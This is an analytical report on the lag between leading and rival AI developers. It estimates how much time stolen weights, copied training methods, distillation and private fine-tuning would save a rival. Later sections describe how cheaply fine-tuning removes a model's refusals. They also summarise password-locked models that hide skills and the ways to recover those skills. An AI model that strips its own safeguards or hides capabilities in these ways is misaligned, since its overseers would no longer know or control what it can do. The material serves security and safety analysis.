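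By November some reports suggested that the lag was growing. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and argued that new restrictions on Chinese developers would add to it, but gave no calculation for the nine months. It also cited Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 as if it covered general intelligence, when Epoch had measured only hacking. The lag may well be growing, but no measurement has yet confirmed the nine-month projection.

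### Why rivals are behind, and why not further

Chips are the most obvious reason for the lag. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and researchers estimate that this difference alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. If that is right, something else is shortening the lag by about six months.

Talent is one possible explanation for China's progress. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. A chip shortage has also pushed researchers there to use chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence credits China's recent gains to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese hardware. It concludes that American export controls may be less useful than their supporters hope.

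Open publication probably helps too, because Chinese developers can study and build on one another's open-weight models without starting from nothing.

80,000 Hours attributes the short lag mainly to Chinese developers copying American models through distillation, though several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it. 80,000 Hours also stresses that much of China's computing power comes from American chips, which Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle, or rent in data centres abroad. On this view, gaps in export controls partly explain the short lag.

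If rented chips matter most, closing the rental route should lengthen the lag. If copying matters most, better defences against distillation should lengthen it. If talent and open publication matter most, neither measure would change the lag much. In the autumn of 2026 the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Because both happened within a few months, a longer lag in 2027 would not be enough to tell which had worked.

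## How much time would stolen weights save a rival?

The lag of four to eight months applies to rivals that train their own models. A rival that copied the leader's weights would skip the training and only need to get the model running. A company that already builds large models would probably need days or weeks to get a first copy working and about a month to run it efficiently. If the normal lag is seven months and setup takes one, the theft saves six months. The saving is temporary because the leader keeps building better models while the copy stays the same.

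### What a thief has and still lacks

The weights contain the result of almost everything the developer paid for. According to a study of how to protect weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million. In RAND's view, someone with a stolen copy needs only two more things to use it, chips to run it and the architecture, which is how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many employees know. A thief might also infer it from the weights.

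That list covers what a thief needs to get text out of a model, but tasks such as hacking seem to require a little more. The models in AISI's simulated attacks worked through long sequences of commands, which requires extra software around the model. A thief without the developer's tools would probably get worse results at first and need some weeks to improve them.

The thief also needs people who know how to run large models. Such people aren't rare, and companies commonly run models that somebody else trained. The software company Notion, for example, used the American company Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product, as Greig reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Open-weight models usually come with instructions and code, which stolen weights might lack. A leading Chinese developer employs engineers who could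 work out what is missing, while a criminal gang might have to hire them.

The times in the table are rough judgements and assume that the thief already trains large models. The one-month figure for efficient use comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about an AI race, so it is also a guess.

| What the thief still needs | Rough time |
|---|---|
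| The architecture, and code that loads the weights | days to weeks |
| Chips for a single copy | none, if it has spare servers |
| Tools for running commands and long tasks | weeks |
| Efficient use of its own chips | about a month |
| Chips for very large numbers of copies | months to years |
| The ability to train a better successor | months to years |

Stealing the weights would also free a rival from the developer's control. The Greek news site Protothema notes that a thief could run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. The developer couldn't monitor the thief's requests or cut off access. If the developer had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, it would still tend to refuse them at first, but the thief could try to remove that behavior by fine-tuning.

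### Eight chips or a quarter of a million

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. If it has P parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights, each parameter takes up b bytes, and one chip has m bytes of memory, then the weights alone need at least

P × b / m

chips, rounded up. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, or 1 TB. If each chip has 141 GB of memory, 1,000 ÷ 141 is 7.1, so the thief needs eight. Together they hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is working on.

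| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Minimum number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 8 |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2 TB | 15 |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 10 TB | 71 |

Storing each number in fewer bytes lets a model run on fewer chips, but the lost precision can make the model worse. Even the largest model in the table would need fewer than a hundred chips. Export controls that leave a rival with thousands of chips therefore can't stop it from running a stolen model.

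One copy might be enough for a small number of attacks. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt at its simulated network attack would cost less than $500. A newer, larger model may well cost more, but an intelligence service could still afford to use it to try to break into a few dozen networks.

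Large-scale research takes far more compute. In *AI 2027*, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, each running at 30 times human thinking speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the rival Chinese project the equivalent of at least two million leading 2024 chips, and OpenBrain twice as much, so 6% of OpenBrain's compute is equivalent to at least 240,000 of those chips. The copies don't each need 71 chips, because many can share the same loaded weights.

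Even this workforce speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold, because its ideas still have to be tested in experiments, which also need chips. A thief with less compute could run fewer workers and fewer experiments. China has far less AI computing power than the United States, so a stolen model would probably help Chinese hackers before it helped Chinese AI researchers.

A thief could ease the shortage by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, warns that Chinese developers could get around chip controls this way. The smaller models would need less computing power to run, but they would take time to train and would probably be less capable than the original.

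### Why the gain wears off

The time saved depends on when the theft happens. Suppose the leader finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 4, and a rival working alone would match it in month 10. A rival that steals the weights in month 0 and needs one month to set up can use the capability in month 1, nine months early. Anyone who first learns of the capability at release, in month 4, has a warning time of −3 months. If the theft happens on release day instead, the rival can use the model in month 5, saving only five months. This is one reason The Cipher Brief considers internal models more valuable to steal.

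Either way, the rival's advantage over working alone ends in month 10, when it would have had an equally good model anyway. By then the leader has had ten more months to improve its own model. To stay close, the rival has to steal again or build something better from the copy.

Building a better model than the stolen one is difficult because the weights don't come with a record of how the developer made them. A thief can run and modify the model but may not know how to make the next version. RAND points out that reproducing a model takes the compute, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it. Training a new model from scratch also takes far more chips than running the stolen one.

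However, a stolen model could speed up the rival's research, and that part of the gain would last. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If a stolen model makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast and compute grows as before, overall progress is 1.25 times as fast. The rival then makes 7.5 months of progress in six months, a lasting gain of 1.5 months. If the model triples the speed of algorithmic research, overall progress doubles and the lasting gain is six months. Both results are upper limits, because the rival's own models would have sped up its research somewhat anyway.

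How quickly a thief loses the advantage it gains from stolen weights depends largely on how useful AI has become for AI research. If the stolen model helps only a little, the thief ends up roughly where it would have been without the theft, but if the model can do much of the research, a thief with enough chips could stay permanently closer to the leader.

A short lead can also do lasting harm. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although American officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's view that an adversary who stole these discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Foreign intelligence services may already be storing encrypted messages,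 hoping to read them later. If a thief gained six months and used that time to read them, the leader could not make them secret again.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, gives enough numbers to follow a theft from beginning to end. In mid-2026, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its rival OpenBrain. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February. OpenBrain notices the same morning and tells the White House.

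DeepCent then has to get the model working well on a mixture of chips that are, on average, worse than OpenBrain's. With Agent-2's help, it needs about a month to use its chips almost as efficiently as its American competitors use theirs. In the formula, L is one month and D is close to zero, so the White House has about a month of warning. The warning doesn't help much. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

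OpenBrain moves on to Agent-3 in March. By August DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further, but it is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at half the pace, mainly because it has less compute. It has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain and must train its own models from then on.

DeepCent has cut its lag from six months to two, but only partly because of the stolen weights. The Chinese government had also pooled the country's researchers and chips, and spies had passed on algorithmic secrets. Despite the shorter lag, DeepCent is probably further behind in capability, because OpenBrain's AI now speeds up its research much more. In early 2026 the speed-up was 1.5-fold, so six months contained as much algorithmic progress as about nine months of unaided work. In August 2027 it is 25-fold, so two months contain as much as 50.

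The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. If AI doesn't automate most research by 2027, Agent-2 is worth less to a thief and OpenBrain's lead grows more slowly. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume American companies have about seven times as much compute as China, less than half the 16-fold ratio that 80,000 Hours reports. With a larger gap, DeepCent would have gained less from the same theft. A victim that took months to notice the theft would have had no warning.

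### How well developers protect their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | What the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
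| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop such operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

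The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a rough scale, and an SL4 rating wouldn't guarantee that a state-backed group would fail.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

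In Protothema's summary of their replies, neither company disputes the rating. Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and said that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI said model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had already said in a risk report that August that it considered its measures insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, while maintaining that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about insiders fits a rating slightly below SL3, the first level that is supposed to stop them.

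OpenAI was already tightening its security when DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, and it then sped up the changes. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, describes fingerprint checks, computers with no internet connection and a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. OpenAI also limited which employees could learn about new algorithms.

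Going further would be slow and expensive. Rosen's list includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. RAND expects some of the work for SL5 to take years. A developer that starts that work only after its model shows a dangerous capability will probably be too late to protect that model.

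### The record so far

According to the International AI Safety Report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025. Representative Ro Khanna opened an inquiry into the subject in September 2026. Accounts of the Financial Times report published three months later describe weak defences but no completed theft.

However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

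Thefts of AI secrets other than weights are better documented. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of system designs, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, describes a study by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, whose authors had heard of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre. They didn't name the company or say that the stolen intellectual property included weights. In October 2026, outside security testers used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's staff messages on Slack. The blogger thezvi's *AI #192* discusses the hack but doesn't suggest that the testers reached any weights.

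The closest case to a theft of weights since then involves Fireworks, the company that ran models for Notion. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the data they accessed included a few customers' unfinished model weights. Fireworks is a hosting company, not a frontier developer, and the criminals mainly wanted access credentials to resell.

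The case does show how long disclosure can take. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and said publicly three days later that it had seen no sign of leaked model data. The second intrusion followed on 24 October. Fireworks published the notice that mentioned the weights on 9 November, 34 days after discovering the first intrusion and 16 days after the second. A skilled thief could have had a stolen model running by then.

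The public record probably misses the most serious attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also says most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. If a rival can use a stolen model after one month and the theft stays hidden for two years, the warning comes 23 months after the rival can first use the model.

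## How much time do copied methods and copied outputs save?

A rival without a leading developer's weights can still copy the developer's training methods or train its own model on answers from the developer's model. If the copied methods cut the compute the rival needs to a third, they would probably save it three to 18 months. Copied answers probably save less, perhaps six months at most, and the rival can't start collecting them until it has access to the model.

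### From efficiency to months

Training methods keep improving, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs g^t times less compute than today. A secret method that cuts compute needs by a factor of k gives a rival immediately what it would otherwise have had to wait for until g^t = k. The time saved, in years, is therefore

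t = ln k / ln g.

A method worth a factor of 3 saves one year if g is 3 and about 0.6 years if g is 6. The table gives the saving in months for a wider range of values.

| Value of the method (k) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

The faster methods improve, the less time any one secret saves, because the rival would soon have managed without it.

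The formula assumes the rival's compute stays constant. If it also grows by a factor of c each year, the time saved is ln k / (ln g + ln c). For k = 3, g = 6 and c = 5, which is roughly the growth rate for the largest models, the saving falls from seven months to four. So a stolen method saves the most time for a rival that can't get more chips, for instance because of export controls.

A copied method takes longer to help a rival than stolen weights do, because the rival still has to train a model with it. But the benefit lasts longer, because a method that cuts training costs to a third does so for every later model that uses it. The advantage ends when the rival would have found the method itself, or when a better method replaces it.

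### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of g vary widely. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition model, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, the usual figure has been about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to that, including a 2025 guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

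Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = s × ln F + b,

where s is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated s from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

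This result depends heavily on s, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods, regardless of capability, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, the author finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 a year, while an average using the author's subjective weights gives a factor of 60. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year,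 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. The older figure of 3 uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages, where reasoning models made large gains. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which makes their figure more suitable here. A rate that includes copying would overstate how fast a rival improves without it.

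The data are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that developers often don't publish their training compute, so each fitted line may rest on a handful of models. Some of these lines imply absurd rates, including 30,000 times a year. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The author's best guess for the true rate is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over that interval, a method worth a factor of 3 saves from 3 to 19 months.

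### What a secret is worth

Most individual secrets are probably worth much less than a factor of 3. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for most of the gain, and the other changes tested added very little. A spy might still gain a lot by collecting many small improvements. Ten methods that each improve efficiency by 10% together improve it by a factor of 2.6, which saves about six months if g is 6.

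Some methods also help more at larger scale. In the same experiment, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Both are tiny amounts of compute by current standards, and nobody knows how far the pattern continues. If it does, a rival with few chips would gain less from a stolen method than the developer it stole from. That would weaken the earlier point that a rival short of chips saves the most time.

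Better data may matter more than better algorithms. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe because the two designs aren't that different. It attributes much of the improvement to developers filtering their data and generating new data for particular tasks. A rival could learn the general approach from a conversation, but to get the data it would have to copy large files or pay to recreate them.

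### How methods reach rivals

Methods spread most easily through publication. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published a better balance between model size and training data in 2022. Any developer could use either for free. Methods also spread when developers hire a rival's staff, which is harder to trace because nobody has to copy a file.

In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer who had joined Google in 2019, with stealing AI secrets. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal account. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology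 for Chinese startup* (2026) adds that a Chinese technology company had offered to make him chief technology officer while he still worked at Google. In 2023, he founded his own company in China, which planned to train large AI models.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also has to pay a fine, which is $25,000 according to Business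 Today but $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The Ding case is a proven theft of AI secrets by an individual, but it isn't evidence of a state operation and doesn't show that any rival saved time. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The files would also have been most useful to someone who already had thousands of chips.

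### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a rival's stronger model first chooses the skills it wants, such as programming, and writes many prompts that exercise them. It sends the prompts to the rival's model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to make the teacher's answers more probable, one token at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of q, the training penalty is −ln q, which is 2.3 when q is 0.1 and 0.1 when q is 0.9. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this penalty, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

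A developer that distils its own model can use the teacher model's text and also the probability it gave to every token it could have chosen. An outsider usually sees only the text, so it learns less from each answer and needs more answers.

A teacher model can supply training tasks and grades as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that had Claude generate tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade another model's answers against a list of criteria. The grades then serve as the reward. This lets the student model learn from its own attempts instead of only imitating the teacher's text.

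Distillation seems to work best for skills that a teacher model can demonstrate in text, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through a problem in steps. Skills that the text doesn't reveal are harder to copy. Some developers don't show users a model's full reasoning, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

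A copy can also look more capable than it is. An April 2026 White House memo claimed that distilled models match American ones on "select benchmarks", according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. A model can match its teacher on the tasks in its training data and still fall short on others. The teacher's safeguards also don't reliably carry over, because the company collecting the answers can leave out the refusals.

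DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's language model BERT, is an early example of how much compute distillation can save. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute to train. That is about a 33-fold saving in compute, which the formula converts into almost two years if g is 6.

But two years is far too high for a rival copying today's leading models. DistilBERT was smaller and slightly less capable than its teacher, BERT. BERT's weights were public, so the researchers could use all of its probabilities. They also copied a single small model, whereas a company copying Claude through its public service wants a wide range of difficult skills.

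### The alleged campaigns

In its first detailed accusation, in February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

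The Alibaba figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which is no more than a busy programmer could easily send.

The US government has made similar accusations. In the April memo, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the resulting models appear to match American capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

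In an advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that six named companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The table combines Anthropic's counts for the first four companies with the agencies' allegations, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes.

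| Company | Alleged volume | Skills it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude | customer service, multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges with Claude | programming, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude | programming, tool use, mathematics |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges with Claude | reasoning, grading answers |
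| Z.ai | billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |
| StepFun | no figure | programming, multi-step tasks |

The Chinese government rejects these allegations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that it presents no direct evidence that the state directed them.

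Some copying probably took place. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and that data from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. The advisory isn't fully independent confirmation either, because it repeats, for example, Anthropic's observation that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

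### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

The American agencies describe distillation campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, in a passage of the advisory quoted by CyberScoop. They also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, saying that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

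Others, such as Bloomberg Intelligence, give most of the credit to Chinese researchers. The efficiency estimates lend this view some support. Ho and colleagues found that compute needs fell about sixfold a year even without distilled models, so rapid progress doesn't require copying.

The volumes are also small compared with the data used in pre-training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the alleged Alibaba campaign produced about 29 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150 million, while leading models train on trillions. Copied answers therefore can't have replaced pre-training, which still needs large numbers of chips. But they could have mattered a lot in fine-tuning, where a relatively small amount of good data can change what a model does. The counts cover only Claude, and the companies allegedly copied other American models too.

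The release dates weaken the strongest claims about DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says that DeepSeek used copied outputs to train V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three existed, so their outputs can only have gone into later versions. The original V3 and R1 could have learned from older models on the list, such as the GPT-4 variants, but most of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek first caught up.

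China's lag gives a rough ceiling on the time that distillation saves. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's 16-fold disadvantage in computing power should produce a lag of about 13 months, twice the actual one. Those figures imply that compute needs fall about 13-fold a year, or about 4-fold over the six and a half months between the expected and actual lags. If distillation explained that whole difference, it would therefore reduce compute needs by a factor of about 4, far below DistilBERT's 33. Talent, open publication and rented American chips presumably explain some of the difference too, so distillation alone probably saves less than six months.

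But copying can be quick once a model is available. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was one of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a month before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the allegation is true, the copied answers went into the last weeks of training. Even so, Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models at hacking.

In the earlier example of stolen weights, the leader finished its model in month 0 and released it in month 4, and a rival working alone would have matched it in month 10. Suppose the rival starts distilling on release day, collects answers for six weeks, as Alibaba allegedly did, and trains for another six. If the copying works fully, the rival has the capability in month 7, and anyone who learned of the capability at release has three months of warning. If the rival instead obtained the training methods in month 0,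 and they saved it seven months, it could match the leader in month 3, a month before the release gave any warning, provided it could finish training by then.

Distillation may be slower than this for hacking, because a public model that refuses advanced hacking requests gives a distiller few examples to copy. But the companies allegedly copied mainly programming and tool use, and a model that improves at both will probably also get better at hacking.

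## How far can undisclosed fine-tuning take a model?

A company or government that has a capable model can keep training it in private, whether it built the model, downloaded it or stole it. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals within hours, and within days or weeks it can bring out skills the model already has. Adding a skill the model lacks probably takes weeks to months, and the most thorough public attempt to add hacking skills achieved very little.

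Suppose a model gives no useful answer when asked to break into a particular kind of server. It may know how and refuse, it may have the skill but rarely show it because nobody has trained it to approach such tasks properly, or it may lack the skill. A simple test may not tell these cases apart, but defenders get very different warnings from each. If the model only refuses, testing a version that doesn't refuse will show what a rival could do with it. If the skill is hidden, a little fine-tuning should bring it out. If the skill is missing, no test of the current model will find it, and defenders have to estimate what further training would add.

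### Removing refusals

Undoing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The method worked on the open-weight model Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, without much success. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that when outsiders attack these defences, the best ones survive only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already published thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Users can also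 weaken safeguards by accident, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, so a modified model that no longer refuses isn't good evidence of its owner's intentions.

For hacking, there may be few refusals to remove through fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop attacks without any pushback. Defenders should therefore assume that a rival can use a model's full capabilities from the day its developer publishes the weights.

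### Bringing out hidden skills

Some of the clearest evidence on hidden skills comes from experiments in which researchers hid the skills themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden skill came back, using each model's performance with the password as the benchmark.

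A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, accuracy often stayed well below what the password unlocked, however many demonstrations the researchers used.

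Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill. It worked less well for maths, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

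A short calculation shows why the starting level matters so much. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds one time in ten produces about 64 correct answers in a round of 640 attempts. At one success in 1,000, the chance of getting any correct answer in the round is 47%, and at one in 10,000 it is 6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore quickly strengthen a skill that a model shows occasionally, but it has trouble teaching one that the model almost never shows.

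These experiments probably overstate how easy hidden skills usually are to recover, because the researchers trained the models to perform well before hiding the skill. In a smaller test, recovering the skill took two to four times as much data when models had learned the password rule from the start of training.

### Gains measured in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and estimated the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches the same score with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ reaches without it, the gain is C′ / C.

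Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Some techniques, such as better prompts, needed no training. Where fine-tuning was needed, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, or less than $500,000 for GPT-4 by the estimate Davidson and colleagues use. The table gives some of the fine-tuning results.

| What the fine-tuning taught | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training |
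|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools such as a calculator and a search engine | facts, maths and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% |
| Using a web browser | factual questions | over 13 | about 0.01% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | a range of benchmarks | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| Science and maths, from carefully cleaned text | maths | over 67 | about 10% |
| Following instructions | following instructions | over 3,900 | about 0.3% |

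These gains can be very narrow. The fine-tuning that was worth a factor of 3,900 for following instructions added nothing on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single figure.

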